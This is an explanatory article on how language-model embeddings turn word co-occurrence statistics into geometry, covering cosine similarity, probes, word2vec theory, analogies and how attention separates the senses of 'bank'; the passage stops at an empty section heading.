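# Embedding spaces in language models: how meaning becomes geometry and where that geometry misleads

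## What an embedding is and how similarity is measured

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of language, such as a word, part of a word, a sentence or a whole document. Images and sound recordings can have embeddings too. The spellings of "sofa" and "couch" don't show that the words mean nearly the same thing, but lists of numbers can be compared by degree, so a computer can use embeddings to estimate how close two meanings are. Search engines use embeddings to rank documents, shops use them to recommend products, and some chatbot operators use them to screen requests. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, also use embeddings in their internal calculations.

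The idea is older than these uses. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues described a word's emotional colouring with three numbers, for how pleasant the thing is, how strong an emotion it provokes and how much control it exerts. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the ratings 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4 for "courageous" and 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6 for "heartbreak". Such a list is a vector, and each position in it is a dimension. Three numbers specify a point in ordinary space. Nobody can picture a space with 300 or 3,000 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Because the numbers in a modern embedding come from training on text rather than from a questionnaire, its individual dimensions usually have no clear interpretation.

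A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer". One common scheme keeps the ordinary words whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Splitting words lets a vocabulary of fixed size cover names and rare words that it does not list.

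### Three things called an embedding

Researchers use the one word for three different objects, and much confusion follows from mixing them up.

The simplest kind of embedding is the static embedding, a fixed vector that software looks up in a table. *GloVe* is a widely used table of this kind. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses a release of it with 300 numbers for each of about 400,000 words. Each vector depends only on the word, so "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" yield the same five vectors in a different order, and "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution.

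A language model holds a similar table for its tokens, but the table is only its first step. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to a token's vector something computed from the surrounding tokens. The result at a given layer is the hidden state. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the sum of the token's static vector and the outputs of all layers up to that point. Before the first layer, the sum contains no context, so *From Associations to Activations* (2026) leaves that starting state out of its comparisons. In most chatbots, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Researchers who want one vector for a whole request therefore often take the hidden state of the last token, the only one that the entire text can influence.

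A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage so that it can be compared with other passages. The simplest method averages the vectors of the tokens. Better encoders use contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. *Vector embeddings*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists two current models. By default, the smaller returns 1,536 numbers and the larger 3,072. Each model returns the same number of values whether the input is two words or the maximum of 8,192 tokens.

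One of the three objects can also be made from another. *StaRSE* (2026) describes a method, Model2Vec, that distils a finished text-embedding model into a static table. Embedding a sentence then takes only a lookup and an average, which is fast, but the word vectors no longer depend on context.

### Dot product and cosine

To get the dot product of the vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), we multiply the numbers in matching places and add the results: 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. By Pythagoras, each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

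The dot product is large when two vectors have large values in the same places, which makes it a rough measure of agreement. It also grows when either vector is merely long. Put (6, 8) in place of a, the same direction at twice the length, and the dot product doubles to 48. For vectors built from word counts this is a nuisance, since frequent words have longer vectors and would look similar to everything. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

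cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For a and b this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. With (6, 8) it gives 48 / (10 × 5), which is also 0.96. The value is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is about 16 degrees here. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Many providers, including OpenAI, scale every embedding to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings then equals the cosine of the angle θ between them, and the squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ. Ranking by smallest distance therefore gives the same order as ranking by highest cosine.

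The angle between two vectors is measured at the zero point of the space, so their cosine depends on where that point is. The cosine between Osgood's vectors for "courageous" and "heartbreak" is 0.89, although one word is pleasant and the other painful. This is because all the ratings are positive, which puts all the words in the same part of the space. Subtracting 5 from every rating moves the zero point and lowers the cosine to −0.92, even though the differences between the words stay the same. A cosine of 0.89 therefore means little unless we know how unrelated items score in the same space.

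Two vectors can also both be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose A, B and C are vectors of length 1 at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The cosine similarity is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C. Angles satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the angle from A to C is never larger than the angles from A to B and from B to C added together. One minus the cosine does not satisfy it, since it is 0.29 for each of the two closer pairs but 1 for A and C.

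In the worst case, the angle between two vectors is the sum of their angles to a third. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the third, their similarity to each other is at least 0.62. If each has a similarity of 0.71, their similarity to each other is only guaranteed not to be negative. Many search methods use the triangle inequality to skip parts of a collection, so Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives a bound of this kind that they can use instead. The blog post *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality* treats the failure as less of a problem. A lion resembles a king, as his symbol, and a house cat, as a fellow cat, but a king does not resemble a house cat, because the two resemblances are in different respects. Perhaps a measure of meaning should behave like this.

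### Finding neighbours

The first use of these scores is search. A developer embeds every document once and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the software embeds it with the same model, computes its cosine with each stored vector, sorts the results and returns the top few. This is nearest-neighbour search, which is called dense retrieval when used on documents. It also works on single words. Jurafsky and Martin list the seven nearest neighbours of "frog" in a *GloVe* space as "frogs", "toad", "lizard" and four scientific names for groups of frogs.

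Nearest-neighbour search ranks items by similarity but doesn't show whether any of them are relevant. One example in OpenAI's guide searches food reviews for "delicious beans" and asks for three results. The search will return three reviews even if no customer wrote about beans.

### Scoring along a direction

The second use is classification, where the software has to answer yes or no. The same guide shows how to do this without training examples. The software embeds the words "positive" and "negative", subtracts a review's cosine with "negative" from its cosine with "positive", and labels the review positive if the result is above zero. For vectors of length 1, cosine equals the dot product, so the result is r · p − r · n = r · (p − n), where r is the review, p is "positive" and n is "negative". This is a single dot product with a fixed vector, p − n, which points from "negative" to "positive".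 A vector used this way is a direction, and the dot product measures how far along it a text lies.

Labelled examples give a better direction than two label words do. The difference-of-means direction is the average hidden state of many texts that have some property, such as being harmful requests, minus the average hidden state of many texts that lack it. To classify a new text, we score it by taking the dot product of its hidden state with this direction, then compare the score to a threshold.

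A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states. The usual linear probe also consists of a direction and a threshold, but training picks the direction that best separates the labelled examples, which may not be the difference of means. Suppose one dimension carries the property plus some noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The averages differ only in the first dimension, so the difference of means points along it and its scores keep the noise. A trained probe can remove the noise by subtracting the second dimension from the first. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this ability as its reason for preferring means to probe weights, and also reports that the probes are less stable. Across five training runs on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar versions of each probe had a median cosine of 0.82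 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

A successful probe shows that a property can be read off the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model uses that property, as the Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on such tools warns. Sadeghi and Becker tested something close to this in three models by adding directions to the hidden states and watching the output change. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the property best differed from the one that changed the model's behaviour most in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

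Three numbers describe how well such a classifier works. The detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. The third, AUROC, is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, and it does not depend on the threshold. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains it as the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then eleven of the twelve possible harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold of 0.65 detects two of the three harmful requests and blocks no harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 detects all three but also blocks one of the four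 harmless requests.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still block too many harmless requests to be useful, because most real requests are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 1% stops 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore reports detection at fixed false-block rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Two classifiers should also be compared at the same false-block rate, since either can raise its detection rate just by flagging more requests overall.

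### Likeness in which respect?

All of these methods assume that the distance between two points can model the similarity of two meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe this as a geometric metaphor in a later draft of their textbook. However, two things can be alike in one respect and unlike in another, and a single distance combines those respects into one number.

Coffee and tea are similar because both are hot drinks. Coffee and a cup are barely similar, but they are closely related because people drink coffee from cups. Jurafsky and Martin quote human similarity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, of 9.8 for "vanish" and "disappear" but only 3.65 for "muscle" and "bone". OpenAI describes its embeddings as measuring relatedness, which is a looser notion than similarity. Its guide sorts 1,000 food reviews into four clusters by their embeddings. One cluster is about dog food, one contains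 negative reviews and two contain positive ones. The reviews were grouped by subject in the first cluster and by the customer's opinion in the other three, although nobody had specified either criterion. *Position* (2025) objects to the mixture that current models capture and argues that text embeddings should capture implicit meaning as well as surface meaning.

A similarity score can miss a difference that matters to the user because the measure gives it little weight, because the encoder discarded it, or because the text never contained it. Imagine a space with two dimensions, the first for the subject of a sentence and the second for whether the sentence affirms or denies something about it. A claim sits at (10, 1) and its negation at (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so a search treats them as near-duplicates, although a classifier that scores along the second dimension can separate them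 without error. If the encoder had put both sentences at (10, 0), no direction in the space could recover the difference. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question about opening a lock, their requests have the same embedding because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

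## How word statistics become geometry

The *GloVe* vectors that put "toad" next to "frog" come from text alone, without a dictionary or human ratings. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris set out in 1954. It holds that the statistics of which words occur together carry information about what the words mean. A reader who has never met the word "toad", for example, can learn a good deal about it from seeing it near "pond", "croaked" and "warts". In 1957 another linguist, J. R. Firth, described a word's meaning in terms of "the company it keeps". *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) treats this idea as the philosophy behind every kind of word embedding.

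Early methods counted words first and compressed the counts afterwards. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to latent semantic analysis, which in 1990 tabulated terms against documents and compressed the table into short vectors. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) then introduced word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Word2vec adjusts its vectors as it moves through the text instead of building a table, and it learned good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. One version predicts the middle word from the words around it, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the middle one (*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, 2013). In the usual form of skip-gram, each step raises the dot product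 of two words that occurred together and lowers it for pairs drawn at random, which makes word2vec an early case of contrastive training. *GloVe* (2014) used a table of counts again and fitted its vectors to the logarithms of those counts.

### Comparing a count with chance

Raw counts are a poor guide, because "the" occurs near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

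PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) is the probability of finding i and j together within a window of, say, sixteen words on either side. Two words that each have a frequency of 0.01 would co-occur with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 if words were distributed at random. If the actual probability is 0.001, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. A PMI of zero means the pair co-occurs exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means it co-occurs less often. A pair that never co-occurs has a PMI of minus infinity.

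Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that, given enough dimensions, word2vec's training would make the dot product of every two vectors equal to the PMI of their words, apart from adjustments that depend on the training settings. But real word vectors have a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of many thousands, so their dot products can only approximate the table of PMI values. The proof did not establish which approximation word2vec finds.

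### From the table to coordinates

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its training objective with a simpler function that nearly matches it when the vectors are small, and solved that version exactly. The solution depends on a normalised co-occurrence table, M*:

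M*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ] / [ ½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)) ]

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the observed and chance probabilities. For the pair above, M* is 0.0009 / 0.00055 = 1.64. M* and PMI almost agree when the ratio to chance is close to 1. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, M* is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41. They differ more at the extremes because M* always stays between −2 and 2. A pair that never occurs together has an M* of −2 and a PMI of minus infinity.

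Getting from this table to vectors takes one idea from linear algebra. Write down a list with one number per word and multiply the table by it. Usually the result is a quite different list. For a few special lists, the eigenvectors, the result is the same list multiplied by a single factor, the eigenvalue. An eigenvector with its eigenvalue is an eigenmode, and the modes with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the table. Karkada and colleagues proved that training a model with d dimensions yields the d modes with the largest eigenvalues. If φ is the eigenvector of mode m, scaled to length 1, and λ is its eigenvalue, then the coordinate of word i in that mode is

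w(i, m) = √λ · φ(i)

up to a rotation of the whole space, which changes no distance or angle. The dot product of two such vectors approximates their entry in M*, and no other vectors with d dimensions come closer in total squared error.

The definition of an eigenvector also explains why words with similar companions end up close together. It can be rearranged as

φ(i) = (1/λ) Σ M*(i, j) φ(j), summed over all words j

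so a word's coordinate is a weighted sum of every word's coordinate, with its own row of the table as the weights. Two words with the same row therefore get the same vector, even if they never appear in the same sentence. A writer who has used "sofa" has little need of "couch", but both words turn up near "cushions" and "leather".

To check the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on two billion tokens of Wikipedia. On a standard test of word analogies, word2vec scored 68.0%, and vectors computed directly from M* scored 66.3%. Vectors computed the same way from PMI scored only 8.4%, because the fit mostly reproduces the huge negative values of rare pairs. Replacing every negative PMI with zero raised the score to 50.6%. The largest modes were topics. The words closest to the first included names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", those closest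 to the second included "government" and "council", and those closest to the third included "adjacent" and "located". By the hundredth mode, no topic was recognisable. Word2vec also learns the modes roughly one at a time, largest first, so a model with few dimensions has the broad topics but lacks the finer distinctions. The proof requires a particular weighting of word pairs that real word2vec follows only approximately. The main reason to think the theory also describes real word2vec is that word2vec and the vectors from M* scored nearly the same.

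### Seasons, months and years

For most groups of words, only a computer can find the eigenmodes. The seasons are simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that the entry in the table is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. Winter's row, in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, and each later row is the same sequence shifted by one place. The table has these four eigenmodes:

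| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

For example, multiplying winter's row by the second list gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is 0.8 times winter's value of 1. The first mode has the same value for all four seasons, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two modes have the same eigenvalue. Scaling them to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8 puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points lie on a circle in the order of the year.

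The eigenvalue repeats because the table looks the same whichever season comes first. This symmetry makes a wave that peaks in winter as strong as one that peaks in spring. Plotted against each other, the two waves trace a circle because they are equally strong and a quarter-turn apart. Winter and summer have a cosine of 0.2 with all four modes, as in the table, but −1 with only the two that form the circle.

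Karkada and colleagues proved in 2026 that the same thing happens for any number of evenly spaced words in a cycle, if co-occurrence depends only on the interval between them. The modes are then sine and cosine waves, which for the months repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. Once the average month is subtracted, a plot of the first two dimensions therefore shows a circle, and adding the third bends the circle into a saddle shape.

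Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence pattern differs from that of other years. How often the names of two American states co-occur depends on the distance between the states, which is a two-dimensional version of the same rule, and the largest modes vary slowly across the map. A linear probe can read a date or a latitude from such vectors because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight scale, and each faster wave improves the approximation.

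The proof covers word embeddings, but similar shapes appear in larger models. The same team found the circle of months and the curve of years in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They found the slow waves across the map of states both there and in a Google text-embedding model. The match isn't perfect. Gemma splits a year into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states for reasons unrelated to history. In the static vectors, "May" is out of place because it is also a common verb. The theory gets the relative sizes of the waves right but usually doesn't predict their absolute size. For large models, then, the theory fits the data well but hasn't been proved. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) takes a step towards a proof, finding that concepts also emerge as the principal components of the training statistics in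 a simplified model of next-token prediction.

### The circle without the months

One experiment shows that the circle doesn't depend on sentences that name two months. Karkada and colleagues describe it as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they actually set every month-month entry in the table to its chance value and left the other counts alone. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original month-month entries.

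The weighted sum above explains how this can happen. The edit changes only 12 of the 25,000 entries in a month's row. The rest still record that "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and together such seasonal words encode the order of the months. To confirm this, the team built a small table of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month-month entries erased, and the months still formed a circle. They did not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The effect also needs compression, because with as many dimensions as words, the dot products would reproduce the erased values.

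So deleting the sentences that state a relation may not delete the relation from the vectors, if enough other words depend on it.

### Chords and stars

A calendar has one kind of symmetry, the shift from each month to the next. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) worked out what other symmetries imply for embeddings. They first recovered the circle of months from a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The predicted and measured positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

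The second case is music. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two major or minor chords occur near each other depends mostly on the musical relation between them and hardly at all on the key. A table of these frequencies that follows this rule exactly needs only 19 numbers instead of 300, and still accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table. The theory then predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The measured vectors matched that prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

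The third case is the night sky. Other researchers had found that large language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. The theory predicts a sphere if co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, and it also predicts finer patterns that the earlier work had not reported. In the hidden states of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the objects' positions matched the real sky with a cosine of 0.92. In vectors computed from four stargazing guides, the cosine was 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. The comparison with shuffled positions is weaker than it looks, since the team chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences track the angles. A simulation suggested that vectors computed from 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would match the sky as well as the model's hidden states do.

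The choice of text mattered more than its quantity. The Wikipedia sample was 130 times as long as the guides and showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky, because its counts mostly came from other uses of the same names. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry. One can say in advance what the geometry should be for months, chords and stars, but not for a word like "justice".

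### Analogies by addition

Word2vec became famous for a different kind of regularity. Its vectors can capture analogies, even though the training objective contains nothing about them. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest vector is often that of "queen". Similarly, *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* reports that France minus Paris is close to Italy minus Rome.

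Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain the effect by describing each word with a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. They assume that each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by a factor of its own, whatever the other attributes are. Let the factor be 1.5 if the two words agree on an attribute and 0.5 if they differ. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on sex, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as chance. "King" and "woman" differ on both, which gives 0.25. (Real kings and queens share many more attributes and occur together far more often than this.)

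Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The PMI of "king" and "queen" is 0.41 − 0.69 = −0.29 (after rounding), with one term for each attribute. Because the terms add, the eigenmodes of the PMI table can give each attribute its own axis. The four words then sit at the corners of a rectangle. "King" minus "man" is a step along the royal axis, and the same step from "woman" ends at "queen". Without the logarithm, the table also has modes for combinations of attributes, such as royal and female together, and including these modes distorts the rectangle. Vectors from the logarithm also did better than vectors from the raw ratio on Wikipedia.

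*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) had already derived the analogies from PMI, with explicit error terms. The attribute model also explains how many dimensions an analogy needs and why it persists when relevant co-occurrences are removed. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrences of the tested word pairs, such as "king" with "queen", accuracy barely fell because, as with the months, the attribute affects thousands of other co-occurrence entries.

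The arithmetic should be treated with caution, however, because its accuracy varies widely between kinds of analogy. To find out why, Karkada and colleagues (2025) took about thirty pairs of words in the same relation and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, such as "went" minus "going". Each difference combined a part shared by all the pairs with what looked like random noise. A few of the largest modes carried most of the shared part, while later ones added mainly noise. Relations with a weak shared part scored badly.

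The scoring is also generous, because an answer counts as right if the correct word is the nearest one, however far away it is. As dimensions are added, Japan plus Paris minus France can land further from Tokyo and still count as right, because the competing words have moved even further away. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) cites a 2017 finding by Rogers and colleagues that scores depend on how closely related the four words are to begin with, in which case the test may not measure analogy at all. Ri (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, cites several studies that cast doubt on whether the four points form a parallelogram, and favours the weaker claim that the two differences point the same way but may differ in length. Korchinski and colleagues say their own model does not cover nested attributes or words with several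 senses. The analogies hold as a general tendency across the table, but not reliably for any particular four words.

### Directions that move together

People who call a thing soft also tend to call it kind, but the attribute model treats attributes as independent. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured this overlap between attributes in the static token vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models. They built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind to cruel or foolish to wise, by averaging the differences between the vectors in ten pairs of antonyms. They then scored 301 words by their cosine with each direction and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales.

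The 28 scales overlapped heavily. Three combinations of them accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. Research in Osgood's tradition had found three such factors in human ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The models reproduced the first clearly and the third approximately. Instead of the survey's strength factor, they had something more like vividness, with "spicy" and "fiery" at one end and "plain" at the other.

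Some of this overlap evidently reflects how people use the words, rather than being an accident of packing many features into limited space. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a standard transformation that removes the correlations between directions, the average agreement with the human ratings fell by about a fifth.

It also means that moving a word along one of these directions moves it along others too. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, a step of 1 along the first is also a step of 0.3 along the second. The team tested whether this affects what a model writes. For instance, they shifted the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" and had the model choose whether winter was more "kind" or more "cruel". Across all pairs of scales, the side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, it averaged about 10 percentage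 points in the smallest model and less in the larger ones.

Kozlowski and colleagues find this encouraging for AI safety, since features such as safe or unsafe may lie in a small shared space that is easy to find and monitor. But sharing a space also makes each feature harder to measure separately. A word's score along a direction from safe to unsafe would reflect both how unsafe and how unpleasant the word is.

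### Shared contexts and shared meaning

The method that turns counts into coordinates uses only the rows of the table, and two rows can be similar for different reasons. "Sofa" and "couch" have similar rows because a writer can swap one for the other. "January" and "February" have similar rows because they share a season, though they aren't interchangeable. Opposites can have similar rows too. For example, "happy" and "sad" both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day" (Diera and Scherp, 2026, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*). A high cosine between two word vectors is evidence that the words occur in similar contexts, but it doesn't show why.

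The table also has only one row for each spelling, so the static vector for "bank" mixes contexts where the word means a riverbank with contexts where it means a lender.

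## How context separates the two meanings of "bank"

"Bank" is a homonym, a word with unrelated meanings. A word with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, is polysemous. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, uses "polysemy" for both cases and lists two more senses of "bank", a long seat and the tilt of an aircraft. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, cite an estimate that about 80% of English words are polysemous, so a table with one vector per word blends meanings in most of its entries.

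### An average of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a blended vector contains. Imagine relabelling every "bank" in a large body of text as either "bank-finance" or "bank-river" and then training a separate vector for each label. Under a simplified model of how text arises, they proved that the original vector is close to a weighted average of the two:

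v(bank) ≈ p · v(finance) + (1 − p) · v(river)

Here p is the share of occurrences with the financial sense. The proof uses an earlier step showing that a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its contexts. If four-fifths of the contexts are financial, they have four-fifths of the weight in that average.

Suppose 80% of the uses of "bank" are financial, the financial sense has the vector (1, 0) and the river sense has (0, 1). The vector for "bank" is then (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.97 with the financial sense and 0.24 with the river sense. If 95% of the uses are financial, the cosine with the river sense drops to 0.05. A list of nearest neighbours would then include words like "lender" and "loan" but not "shore".

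Relabeling a whole corpus by hand is impractical, so Arora and colleagues made artificial homonyms. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the invented words. With ten pairs, the average cosine between the trained vectors and the predicted averages was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7. Real words fitted less closely. When the team built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences, the average cosine between a word's vector and the nearest combination of its senses was between 0.72 and 0.76.

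Arora and colleagues partly recovered the senses from the average by describing every word as a combination of at most five out of about 2,000 shared directions. For "tie", one direction lay near "trousers" and "blouse", another near "scoreline" and "goalless", and another near "wires" and "cables", but the method also returned a direction for opera singers. They also tested the method by giving it a word and 20 short lists of related words, from which it had to pick the lists that described the word's real senses. It found 75% of the real senses, and 65% of its picks were correct, which is about as well as non-native English speakers did. Allowing more than five directions per word didn't help, because the extra directions had weights too small to distinguish from noise.

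A static vector therefore contains a word's common second sense even when cosine similarity barely reflects it, though a rare sense may be lost. However, the vector can't show which sense the word has in a particular sentence.

### How attention adds the context

Attention heads are the parts of a language model's layers that bring in context. A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's current hidden state. It takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every token it can use, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' values, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state of "bank".

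In the phrase "river bank", "bank" starts at (0.8, 0.2) as before. Suppose a head gives "river" a weight of 0.7, the value of "river" is (0, 1), and the other tokens' values are close to zero. The head adds (0, 0.7), which moves "bank" to (0.8, 0.9) and raises its cosine with the river sense from 0.24 to 0.75. If a head in the next layer adds the same amount again, "bank" reaches (0.8, 1.6) and the cosine rises to 0.89. The financial component is still 0.8, but it now contributes much less to the vector's direction. Real models have many heads in each layer, and other components also change the vector.

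Rivière and Trott looked for heads that do this in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Their test sentences come in pairs that differ in one word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the two uses of words like "lamb" are, and Rivière and Trott checked how well the cosine distance between a word's two hidden states predicted those ratings. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and 60% in the best, which has 6.9 billion. The comparable figure for agreement among the human raters was 64%.

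One head in the smallest model gave on average 76% of its attention to the word that settles the meaning, such as "marinated". But in "friendly sort of lamb", that head mostly attended to "of", so it had largely been attending to whichever word came just before. A second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Rivière and Trott then disabled both heads by setting the matrices that produce their queries and keys to zero. The model lost about a fifth more of its score than when they disabled other heads in that layer, which is good evidence that attention to the word that settles the meaning helps to separate the senses. In a model with 410 million parameters, the effect was about thirty times smaller, and it disappeared in the layer that separated the senses best. That model has sixteen times as many heads, and several of them probably serve the same function.

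Pythia reads from left to right, as most chatbots do, so the clue has to come before the ambiguous word. Rivière and Trott had to drop the verbs from their test set for this reason. In "broke the promise", for example, "promise" settles the meaning of "broke" but comes after it. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) points to garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation, as an especially hard case. In "The old man the boat", for instance, "man" is a verb. The paper proposes letting the keys of earlier tokens include information from later ones. Some developers of text encoders remove the left-to-right restriction, but *Causal2Vec* (2025) reports that many language models don't benefit from this. It instead adds an extra token to the input, computed by a small model that reads the text in both directions.

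### Four banks in one paragraph

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) followed the process layer by layer in GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer OpenAI language model. They used independent component analysis, which searches the hidden states for directions along which the distribution of scores is least like a bell curve. Many such directions score high on a few kinds of token and near zero on the rest, which makes them easier to label. Human annotators then gave the directions names such as "Financial" or "Water".

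The test paragraph contains "bank" four times. A woman named Maya stops at a bank before a trip and later sits on a grassy bank by a river. In the last sentence, the word has followed her all day, "first a bank" with counters and vaults, "then a bank" of earth. The four occurrences are identical in the static table, where their strongest directions include "Bank, Mortgage", "Group, Team" and "Letter B", but they separate after that.

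For the grassy bank, "Water" is the strongest direction at layer 8, although "Financial" is still among the top five. By layer 10, "Financial" has dropped out of the top five, which now includes "Crouch, Sit", "Body Movement" and "Area, Field". Liu and Han conclude that no single direction runs from the financial sense to the river sense. The hidden state encodes the whole scene, including Maya's posture.

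The result is different for the "bank" in "bank of earth", whose five strongest directions at layer 10 still include "Department" and "Investment". A reader can tell that this is a riverbank only from the words "of earth", which come after it. When the model reaches "bank", it has just processed a mention of counters, accounts and vaults. The text so far hasn't supplied the river sense, so this hidden state doesn't contain it, and a better measure of similarity wouldn't find it there.

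Liu and Han read the first occurrence, in which Maya has only "stopped at the" bank, as evidence that the model can identify the financial sense from the preceding words alone. This evidence is weak because the static vector for "bank" is already closer to the financial sense, and the model may have kept that default.

A related test better supports the labels. In layer 6, a direction labelled "Financial" scores near zero throughout a sentence about studying in a library. In the sentence about Maya's errand, its score rises at "bank" and stays high around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so it evidently tracks a financial context rather than a single word. Across three models, a second expert tested 127 of the labels that the annotators had been most confident about and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The "bank" example comes from one paragraph, though, so it doesn't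 show how often a model gets a sense right.

### Closer vectors, more different predictions

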